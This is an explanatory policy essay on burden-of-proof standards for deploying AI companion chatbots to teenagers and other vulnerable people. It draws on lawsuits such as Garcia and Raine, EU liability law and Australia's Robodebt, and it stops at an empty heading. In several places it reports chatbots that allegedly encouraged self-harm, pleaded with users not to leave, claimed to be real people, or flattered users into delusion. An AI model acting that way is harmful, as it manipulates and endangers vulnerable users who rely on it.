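# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI is deployed to vulnerable people

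## What a burden of proof is and who counts as vulnerable

A burden of proof is the duty to support a claim with evidence, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove guilt, and if the proof fails the defendant goes free. Product rules also assign burdens of proof. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. By contrast, companies can usually release a new app immediately, and anyone who thinks it is harmful has to show that afterwards.

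Most AI products enter the market the way apps do, although people bring them problems they might once have taken to a friend or a doctor. The most disputed example is companion chatbots, which give humanlike replies and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), cites surveys in which 64% of teenagers used chatbots and 33% had used them for personal interactions such as emotional support or friendship. Nobody yet knows whether these products leave young users better or worse off on balance. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. Somebody still has to decide whether children may use them in the meantime, and a legislature that does nothing is in effect choosing to treat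 them like apps.

### The parts of a burden-of-proof rule

Any burden-of-proof rule has five parts. The first is the default, which is what happens to a product while nobody has proved anything either way. The others are who bears the burden (usually the developer, a regulator or an injured user), what that party must prove, how strong the evidence must be (the standard of proof), and what the product is judged against (the comparator).

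Writers on AI often don't specify what has to be proved. A chatbot can be safe without being beneficial, as it would be if every teenager got bored and closed it after a minute. Bernstein wants companion chatbots to go through approval before sale, as drugs do, but would have companies show only that their products stay within guardrails, do not foster excessive use and do not displace human relationships. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) makes the same comparison with drug companies and also calls only for proof of safety. Both writers seem to have in mind a weaker rule than drug approval, which also requires proof that the drug works.

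The standard of proof can matter as much as the claim. If a developer gives a chatbot to 300 teenagers and none comes to serious harm, the result is still compatible, at the conventional 95% confidence level, with a true rate of serious harm of about one in a hundred. Whether that proves the chatbot safe depends on the standard someone set beforehand.

Whether a chatbot meets its burden of proof can depend on the comparator, the alternative it is judged against. Utah's HB 452, a law on mental-health chatbots, calls for testing to ensure that a chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends this provision as a model. Ambrose, an analyst at a technology-policy think tank, also reports that a shortage of such professionals affects more than 122 million Americans. For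 many teenagers, the realistic comparator is a web search or no help at all, and a chatbot that is riskier than a therapist might still be no worse than going without help.

Lawyers also divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the court remains unconvinced once all the evidence is in. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a proposal for lawsuits over AI training data, shows how the two can fall on different parties. An ordinary presumption under US federal evidence rules would make a developer produce records of what went into its model, but the copyright owner would still have to convince the court. The paper argues for shifting the burden of persuasion too, so that the developer must prove its model clean, because only the developer has the records.

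Chatbot rules also differ in whether they impose a burden of production or of persuasion. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year how often they referred users to crisis services. This is a burden of production only, because an operator that reports an alarming number has still complied. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would add a burden of persuasion. Before anyone could deploy a chatbot, it would have to pass a state-overseen evaluation covering at least five categories of foreseeable harm to minors. If the developer left the evaluators in doubt, the chatbot could not be deployed.

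### One chatbot under three standards

Suppose a company has built Pip, a companion chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds. Nobody has run a trial, and nobody has complained because Pip has had no users. Families have sued the makers of similar chatbots after teenagers formed long attachments to the chatbots and died, but some users say such chatbots kept them alive. A regulator could not honestly say whether Pip will do more good than harm.

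Under a permissive standard, which allows deployment until someone shows harm, Pip goes on sale. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay about safety tests for AI models, says some people who work on testing make the same assumption and presume a model is safe if they find no evidence of danger. The essay objects that tests may miss many kinds of danger.

Once a threat is credible, a precautionary standard lets the regulator withhold or restrict a product until the developer shows that it is safe. The 1998 Wingspread statement takes this approach to environmental harm. The lawsuits would probably make the threat from Pip credible, so the company would have to show that Pip is safe before launching it. A flashcard app from the same company would pose no such threat and could launch at once.

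With a proof-of-benefit standard Pip also waits, and it needs more to get out. The company must show that Pip works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The difference from precaution appears only when evidence arrives. Suppose a large and well-run study finds that Pip neither harms teenagers nor helps them:

| Standard | Launch day, no evidence | After the study | If nobody ever runs a study |
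| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | On sale | Stays on sale | Stays on sale |
| Precautionary | Withheld or restricted | Goes on sale | Stays withheld or restricted |
| Proof of benefit | Withheld | Stays withheld | Stays withheld |

The last column matters for the company's incentives. Under the permissive standard, the company has little commercial reason to pay for the study, since Pip is already on sale and a bad result could hurt the company. The other standards give it a reason to fund the study.

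The permissive rule risks a false approval, in which Pip is deployed and does more harm than good, while the stricter rules risk a false refusal, in which Pip is withheld but would have done more good than harm. There is some evidence that both dangers are real. Bernstein cites documented cases of suicide and self-harm, but also a study of student users in which 3% reported that the companion chatbot Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports cannot establish what would have happened otherwise, but they are reason enough to take false refusal seriously. False refusal is also harder to notice, because the teenager whom Pip would have helped never uses it and so has nothing to complain about. How bad each mistake would be determines the evidence threshold, which is the probability of benefit above which deployment is the better choice.

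### Whether uneven burdens are legitimate

Under all three standards, one side has to prove more than the other, and some philosophers think this is rarely justified. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that when people are trying to find out what is true, everyone who makes a claim owes reasons for it, and that treating one view as the default shields it from evidence. Their example is stomach ulcers, which doctors in the early 1980s attributed to excess acid. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting in 1983 that a bacterium was involved, other specialists dismissed the work. The US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

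But Dare and Kingsbury make an exception for safety. A handyman who has to borrow a customer's ladder may fairly demand assurance that it is sound, because "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls." In such cases, avoiding one particular kind of error matters more than finding the truth.

Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, reply that uneven burdens are common and that the quarrel confuses two kinds of burden. An attitudinal burden is a requirement to have adequate evidence for a view. A dialectical burden is a requirement to give that evidence to others in a discussion. Dialectical burdens are uneven all the time, even in pure inquiry, because this saves effort. Someone who announces cold fusion, for example, should provide the data, and nobody needs to build a case against it first. Attitudinal burdens are uneven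 only where there is what they call an expected utility imbalance. Suppose someone has no more reason to think a ladder safe than unsafe. Climbing it would let them clean the gutters if it is safe but might kill them if it is not. Avoiding death is worth more than having clean gutters, so a person needs evidence to climb the ladder but not to stay on the ground.

On deployment, the two papers agree that the burden may be uneven where safety is at stake. It is harder to decide which side should bear more of it. The ladder is an easy case because someone who stays on the ground loses almost nothing. A lonely teenager who is kept from Pip might lose a good deal, and the larger that loss, the weaker the case for a heavy burden on the developer. Dare and Kingsbury themselves concede that doctors may have had some grounds for demanding more evidence for antibiotics, since the existing acid treatment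 healed about 95% of ulcers with few side effects. Those patients lost little by waiting, but people lose much more when existing help is poor or absent.

The dispute also helps prevent the common mistake of treating a precaution as a finding of harm. In Aijaz and colleagues' version, the man who declines to climb the ladder can remain agnostic about whether it is safe. Likewise, a regulator that keeps Pip off the market has not thereby shown that Pip is harmful. Researchers studying whether companion chatbots harm teenagers should require equally strong evidence for either answer, whatever the regulator does in the meantime.

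### Why one party should carry the burden

Unequal stakes explain why a default might lean towards caution, but they don't settle who should gather the evidence. The party with the best access to the facts may also have a motive to hide them. Dare and Kingsbury compare income tax with used cars. Most tax authorities make taxpayers prove their income, because taxpayers keep the records. The buyer of a used car has to look for faults even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to hide them. A chatbot company resembles the taxpayer because it holds the chat logs, and the seller because it profits if nobody reads them. Making the user look for faults would work badly for Pip, since a 14-year-old cannot inspect how a language model will behave over six months of conversation. *Shifting the burden of proof* offers a way round the conflict of interest, in which developers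 supply the evidence and a government or government-approved body reviews it.

The party that creates a risk often also holds the information about it. Judge Christopher Weeramantry gave this reason for reversing the burden of proof in a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear testing. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the reasoning to AI developers, who "should fully understand the threat posed by their products" before selling them. Developers may not meet that standard. Before launch, Pip's developer may know as little about the risks as everyone else, and its main advantage is that it can run the tests. The argument from information gets stronger once people are using the product and the developer has logs of that use.

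Another reason to put the burden on developers is that they can often pay for the research. The Philadelphia Inquirer piece would put it "on the trillion-dollar firm, not on the 10-year-old", partly for fairness and partly because the firm can pay for a study. Bernstein adds that a company that builds a less addictive chatbot on its own loses users to rivals that do not. A duty on every developer would remove that disadvantage. The argument from ability to pay is weaker for small developers, though, because a trial that a large firm could easily afford could bankrupt a start-up with a better product.

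There are also reasons to put the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI. Ambrose argues that bans cut young people off from round-the-clock support, lead to age checks for adults and raise free-speech problems under the First Amendment. Ambrose would limit safeguards to documented harms. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services similarly weighs the risks of inaction against those of untested policies. This position has some merit, since a ban has side effects of its own. But someone has to document the harms, and the public couldn't meet that burden without independent testing or incident reporting.

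Consent also matters, because an adult who tries an unproven product can at least choose the risk. Ambrose says that the ability to reason about long-term consequences is fully developed at around 15 or 16, and would rely on parental controls until then. Bernstein answers that minors routinely get around parental controls, and that the part of the brain that governs impulse control doesn't mature until the mid-twenties. If users' consent is what excuses a developer, the developer's burden should be heavier the less able users are to consent.

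### Who counts as vulnerable

Vulnerable people are traditionally identified by listing them. According to Traianou and Hammersley's *Interrogating the Concept of Vulnerability in Social Research Ethics*, research ethics codes typically name young children, people with learning difficulties, sex workers, prisoners, people in poverty and the seriously ill. Lists are easy to apply, and they tend to grow. For AI policy, Masaar's *Protection of Vulnerable Groups* borrows a list with twelve entries, including youth, the elderly and ethnic minorities. Some philosophers instead hold that everyone is vulnerable, because everyone depends on others. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that this view risks overlooking the differences that call for targeted protection.

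The bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed a middle way in 2009, under the motto "layers, not labels". A person has layers of vulnerability that come and go with circumstances. In Luna's example, retold in *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration*, a woman is vulnerable because she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights, not because she is a woman, and she is more vulnerable if she is also poor and cannot read. In *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability* (2019), Luna described layers as dispositions that, like the fragility of glass, cause harm only under some stimulus. She also introduced "cascade" vulnerability, for layers that can set off others. A 15-year-old Pip user might have layers from age, a recent bereavement and a lack of friends at school. The stimulus could be a design choice, such as the plea "Please don't leave, I need you!", which Bernstein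 quotes from a companion chatbot whose user tried to leave.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, apply this thinking to chatbots. They ask which rule should govern a 78-year-old who lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, when the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict. They also note that someone who is not vulnerable in January may be by March, after a divorce or a diagnosis. A list of vulnerable groups restricts some people who need no protection and misses others who do. They propose that systems respond instead to the situation: the user's condition, the topic, how the user's relationship with the chatbot is developing, and features such as persistent memory. But they would still treat minors as a vulnerable group. They think the gravest risk to a child is that a chatbot shapes expectations about relationships before the child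 can question them, which often leaves no trace in the conversation.

A regulator deciding whether Pip may go on sale has more reason to use some labels, because it has no conversations to examine and can only ask what kind of person will use the product. Layers become visible later, so they suit duties that apply while the product is running. But *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how the "vulnerable" label can keep people with mental illness out of research, so that little is learned about them. A strict burden of proof then keeps the product off the market until there is evidence that researchers have no permission to collect.

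Four vulnerable groups dominate the discussion of AI. The first is children, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) observes that binding protective duties exist almost exclusively for them. It attributes this to clearer evidence and a stronger political constituency, and would extend the same principles to all ages. For people in mental distress, a chatbot that agrees with everything may reinforce a delusion. Isolated older people can come to rely on an AI companion that displaces what human contact they have, though Luna's *'Vulnerability', an Interesting Concept for Public Health* (2014) warns against treating old age itself as the problem. Welfare claimants, and poor families more widely, differ from the other groups because an agency chooses the system and applies it to them. Masaar cites the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model for predicting child abuse and neglect that critics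 say oversamples the poor. A family screened this way cannot opt out, as a teenager can by closing Pip, and may not know that the software exists.

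## Allowing deployment until harm is shown

Under the permissive standard, a court can order a remedy for a harmful product only after a user has been harmed and someone has noticed the harm, traced it to the product and brought a claim. If any of these steps doesn't happen, the product stays on sale unchanged. Even if they all happen, the product may gain millions of users in the meantime.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional and real characters. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, takes its account from his mother's complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. The app was rated for ages 12 and up. Within months Sewell had quit the basketball team and was spending more time alone.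 His parents noticed and took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media, and nobody traced the harm to the app in time.

Character.AI launched on the web in late 2022. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024, and by that November the app had more than 10 million downloads. The judge first ruled on Garcia's claims in May 2025. The company did not announce until October 2025, about three years after launch, that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

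For companion chatbots, the hardest step in showing harm is likely to be attributing it to the chatbot. A teenager might become withdrawn because of a chatbot, a break-up or an illness that would have come anyway, and the parents who see the change usually don't see the conversations. If the harm is also rare, no single doctor will see enough cases to suspect a pattern.

### What an injured user has to prove

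In a US product liability case, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective, the defect caused an injury, and the injury led to damage the law compensates. The standard of proof is "more likely than not". Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to show that the company was careless, so it matters a great deal whether a chatbot counts as a product.

Teaching slides from George Mason University (2026) list manufacturing, design and warning defects in products. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a crack in one ladder from a sound production line. Chatbot suits mostly allege design or warning defects, because the complaint is about how the company meant the product to work. A plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired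 by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* make this argument about ChatGPT.

Causation is harder to prove, especially if the user was already ill. Suppose that among 100,000 teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts, 10 would die in a given year without a chatbot and 15 die with it. The chatbot caused five of the deaths, but nobody can tell which five, so the chance that it caused any particular death is only one in three. If statistics were the only evidence, all 15 families would lose. Families could win only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk, and then all of them could, including those whose children would have died anyway.

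Chat logs can give a particular family stronger evidence than these averages, for example by showing that a chatbot talked a teenager out of confiding in a parent. But the court also needs to know what the teenager would have done without the chatbot, which a log doesn't record. The company may also hold the only complete copy. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that a judge had to order OpenAI to hand over a man's logs in a suit by his ex-girlfriend, who said he was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her.

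The rest of the evidence is harder to get. To show that a safer design was possible, a claimant may need the company's internal tests, its rejected designs and its data on how people use the product. US courts can compel a company to produce such records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. But the claimant first has to write a complaint detailed enough to survive a motion to dismiss, largely without those records.

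### Garcia: a chatbot as a product

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on an earlier chatbot at Google, which later rehired them. Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' output was speech that users had a First Amendment right to receive. It also argued that the app was not a product. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the reasoning is that strict liability covers tangible goods, and the app is software.

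The judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that Character.AI is a product for claims about flaws in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" users encounter there. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) traces this approach to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which claimants challenged features such as endless scrolling rather than the posts themselves.

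The distinction between design and expression is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a social network. Garcia's complaint listed features that look like design choices, such as a "typing" indicator, stuttering and characters that insisted they were real people. But a character's claim to be real consists entirely of words. Similarly, a chatbot's plea to a user not to leave is both an engagement feature and expression, and a court that called it expression would exempt it from strict liability.

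The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' free speech rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words deserve the same protection. The judge also let the claims against Google go ahead, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had supplied a component of the product and known of its dangers.

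The judge was testing only whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a claim, so none of this established that Character.AI caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that they had settled four other cases too. Nolan found no admission of liability in the filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed the suit and, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case. Unless the settlement has fallen through, no court will test the evidence in this case.

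The families may well have been right to settle, but a trial would have brought out internal documents and expert evidence on causation. Without one, regulators, other parents and rival developers know little more about whether such chatbots are dangerous than they did when Garcia sued.

### Raine: the dispute over cause

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him in self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported an allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and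 chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, which, if true, means a safer design was already available.

OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 filing, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), the company argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. Neither point settles the question. The referrals could mean that the safeguards worked, or that ChatGPT continued the conversations for months despite repeatedly detecting that he was in danger. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it more likely that he would have died anyway, but it also places him among the users for whom a badly designed chatbot is most dangerous. Under a long-standing principle of US tort law, a defendant takes the victim as it finds him. A prior illness is therefore no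 defense if the product made the outcome worse, but the family still has to prove that it did.

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the chat logs. OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

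The case has moved slowly since. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI on February 3, over the objection of Adam's father. The order paused all 12 suits until a judge took charge of the group, and barred motions to compel discovery in the meantime. Grouping the suits should save effort, since they concern the same company and product, and the lawyers who asked for it expected to go through terabytes of data. But it also made the Raines, who were the first family to sue, wait for the other plaintiffs.

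Whether ChatGPT is a product is still disputed. OpenAI says it is a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Google argued in another suit in May 2026 that chatbots' changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Garcia* is a ruling by a single federal trial judge and does not bind California's courts.

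In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, a group that represents several of the families, filed three more suits and expects them to join the California proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the group, had no history of mental illness. If a court accepts that description, OpenAI could not use the prior-illness argument it makes in *Raine*. The claimants would still need to rule out other causes, and the group says a police investigation found no other cause in his family or emotional life.

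### Making claims easier to prove

A legislature or court can leave products free to launch and still make it easier to win a claim afterwards. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that injured its operator, California's supreme court held that once a claimant proves that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that the manufacturer holds most of the technical evidence. Under this rule, a developer has to prove benefit only after someone has been hurt and has proved causation. Proving causation is the hardest part for the families suing OpenAI. Legislatures can also create new rights to sue, as in California's SB 1119.

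The European Union has gone further with Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, a question US courts are still arguing over. People can seek compensation for medically recognized harm to their psychological health. Courts must consider the needs of a product's intended users when deciding whether it is defective, so they would judge Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers, by the safety that teenagers need.

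Claimants must still prove defect, damage and causation. But under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Article 10 then lets the claimant rely on presumptions:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
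| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical or scientific reasons, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

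The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the parents of a 15-year-old in Lyon have some of their child's conversations with Pip and a psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression. That might be enough for a disclosure order. If Pip's developer withheld its test results, the court would presume that Pip was defective. If the developer handed over 40,000 pages about a model that nobody fully understands, the parents could argue that proof was excessively difficult and that they needed to show only a likely defect and a likely link to the depression. If judges read "likely" as "more likely than not", this last presumption adds little in countries that already use that standard.

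The directive leaves other gaps. Its recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's replies are information, which would reopen the dispute in *Garcia* over the distinction between an app and its expressions. A company also escapes liability if scientific knowledge when the product was under its control did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. The defense could be strong when hardly anyone has studied what companion chatbots do to teenagers, and it gives developers little reason to pay for research that would weaken it.

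In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, including those against organizations that make or use AI systems. If a claimant proved fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. A person harmed by an agency's careless use of an algorithm, with no defective product involved, therefore has to rely on national law.

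### What incident reports can reveal

Lawsuits reveal only a few harms, so researchers also collect reports of incidents. In the largest such study of children, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI was materially involved and someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Most came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries (1,143), and the rest from two other public databases, AIAAIC (141) and the AI Incident Database (47). The incidents involve many kinds of AI besides chatbots, including TikTok's recommendations and a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun.

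After a pilot round, two researchers independently coded the remaining incidents and settled disagreements by discussion. Each incident received one code for the main harm to an individual, one for any wider harm to society and one for the failure most directly involved. The most common individual harms were to dignity and identity (475 incidents), followed by psychological harm (409), loss of autonomy (135), physical harm (85) and loss of privacy (75). Sexualized depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The psychological harms included 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

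In 779 incidents, or 59%, the main failure was in how people had deployed or governed the system. Misuse accounted for 297, and faults in the model's behavior for 196. The researchers conclude that testing a model before release would miss many of the harms. Their example is a companion chatbot that breaks no content rule in any single reply but makes users dependent on it over weeks.

However, the classification of failures is not very reliable. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement about failures was 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and by convention anything below 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Agreement about harms was higher, at 0.73.

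A bigger problem is that the counts can't be turned into rates. Nobody knows how many children used these systems without incident, or how many the systems helped, so 69 reports of self-harm could come from a dangerous product or from a fairly safe one with very many users. The databases also rely mostly on English-language news and legal reports, and one product can generate many entries. Jiao and colleagues stress that slow, private harms such as growing dependency rarely produce an event that anyone reports. For example, a girl's gradual withdrawal from her friends is less likely to reach a newspaper than a fake nude image circulating around a school.

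Incident data can therefore show that a kind of harm happens and suggest where to look for its cause, but they cannot show whether a product does more harm than good. This limits how useful the data are under the permissive standard. Companies also have no general duty to report incidents involving children, though the study calls for one.

### The case for letting products launch

The best case for the permissive standard starts with the benefits lost by waiting. If Pip helps lonely teenagers, they go without that help for as long as its launch is delayed. Developers also learn things from use that they cannot learn from tests. The dependency that Jiao and colleagues describe takes weeks to form, so no quick test before launch would find it. A mistaken ban may also last for years, because it prevents people from gathering the evidence that would overturn it.

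Ambrose makes a version of this case in an August 2026 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose sees the nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced by then as the latest case of a familiar panic, with lawmakers copying age checks and bans from social media. But Ambrose stops short of a purely permissive standard, accepting that child suicides and other recent events establish a need for regulation. Ambrose wants Congress to require device makers to offer an optional "child flag" that signals to apps that a user is underage, and also recommends better parental controls, more research funding and rules for conversations in which a child mentions suicide. Ambrose opposes time limits, warning labels and bans for all minors, and warns lawmakers against scapegoating sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree.

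The argument from early benefits is partly circular. If Pip would have 100,000 users, a year's delay would lose 100,000 user-years of benefit if Pip is good for them, or prevent as many user-years of harm if it is bad. Delay is a net loss only if we already have reason to think that Pip is probably beneficial, or that its benefits would be larger than its harms. This is fair to assume about a flashcard app, but whether it is true of a companion chatbot is the question in dispute.

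Companies do learn from how their products are used. OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve on the day the Raines sued, and Character.AI restricted minors as lawsuits mounted. But in both cases the public saw the change only after children had died and their families had gone to court. A company could learn sooner by studying its own logs and publishing the results, which the permissive standard allows but does not require.

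Liability is supposed to supply the missing incentive, but it works only if claims usually succeed. If each serious injury does $10 million of damage but only one in five leads to a successful claim, the company can expect to pay $2 million per injury. A safeguard that costs $3 million for each injury it prevents would then be well worth it for society but lose the company money. The EU's presumptions should narrow this gap by helping more valid claims succeed.

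The reaction to Character.AI's restrictions on minors supports Ambrose's warning about bans. When the company announced the restrictions, even lawyers for families suing it worried that suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on its chatbots could hurt them. However, those users would not have been dependent if the company had kept minors out from the start, so the episode also supports settling the question of minors' access before launch.

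The weakest part of the ITIF position is its reliance on "documented harms". The incident study suggests that sudden and shocking events are more likely to be documented. Safeguards limited to documented harms would therefore do the most about explicit conversations on suicide and the least about gradual dependency, which many critics of companion chatbots fear most. The research Ambrose calls for could eventually fix this, but researchers would have to do it while children were using the products.

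### Robodebt: when the people affected had to disprove a debt

Robodebt was the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019. Welfare recipients could not opt out of it, as a chatbot user can, or choose when to begin a dispute, as a family that sues can. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, but it put the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it. An AI system used the same way could do the same.

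Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records usually gave income for a longer period, often a year, so the scheme divided the total evenly among the fortnights. A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and correctly claim benefits while out of work for the other half. Averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the system would calculate a debt.

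Before Robodebt, officials often checked such discrepancies with employers. Under the new scheme, the government sent recipients a notice and left them to produce payslips or bank records, sometimes several years old. Many recipients had moved house, changed jobs or lost touch with a business that had closed. If they did not reply or could not find the records, the averaged figure stood. The government presumed the debt existed and put the burden of disproving it on the recipient, even though the agency had legal powers to get the records from employers.

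Some recipients did challenge their debts, and from 2017 members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Because decisions at that level of the tribunal were unpublished, other recipients did not learn of them and the scheme continued. It collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was not valid.

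When he approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that from about 381,000 of them.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. Its 57 recommendations included a legal framework for automated decisions in government and a body with the power to monitor and audit them.

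The government agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The claimants later reopened the case using evidence from the Royal Commission. In September 2025, almost six years after conceding that the method was unlawful, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

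## Withholding deployment until safety is shown

The usual argument for precaution starts with products that regulators left alone for too long, such as asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos caused lung disease because nobody had proved the link, and by the time someone did, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. A precautionary standard lets a regulator act before harm is proven, but versions differ widely in what they require and of whom.

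### Rio and Wingspread

Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. They can still decline to act for other reasons, such as a measure's cost, and the principle does not specify who has to produce evidence.

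The Wingspread statement is stronger because it calls for precautionary measures against threats of harm even if the harm is neither serious nor irreversible. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from the United States, Canada and Europe agreed on it in 1998. It covers human health as well as the environment, and it places the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also requires an open process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including no action.

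Suppose a regulator extended the Rio wording to health and applied it to Pip, the imaginary companion chatbot for teenagers. The regulator could order Pip's developer to add referrals to a crisis line before anyone had proved that Pip was dangerous, but it would have to justify the order, and Pip could otherwise go on sale. Under Wingspread, the developer would bear the burden of proof. So a campaigner who invokes "the precautionary principle" still has to explain who must prove what.

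### Trigger, measure and release

To apply either wording, a regulator must also decide what kind of threat triggers precaution, what measure follows, and what evidence would justify lifting that measure.

The philosopher David Resnik proposes taking reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close precedent or a good fit with what is already known, even if it isn't probable. Its seriousness depends on how much harm it could do and whether the harm can be reversed. The measures could range from a warning label to a ban, and Resnik wants them to be effective, proportional to the threat, cost-effective and consistently applied.

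The Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement both leave open what evidence would justify lifting a precautionary measure. This omission is serious because a developer who wants to prove that a product is safe needs to know which study to run and what result would be good enough. Otherwise, a temporary restriction can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

### What the toy tests found

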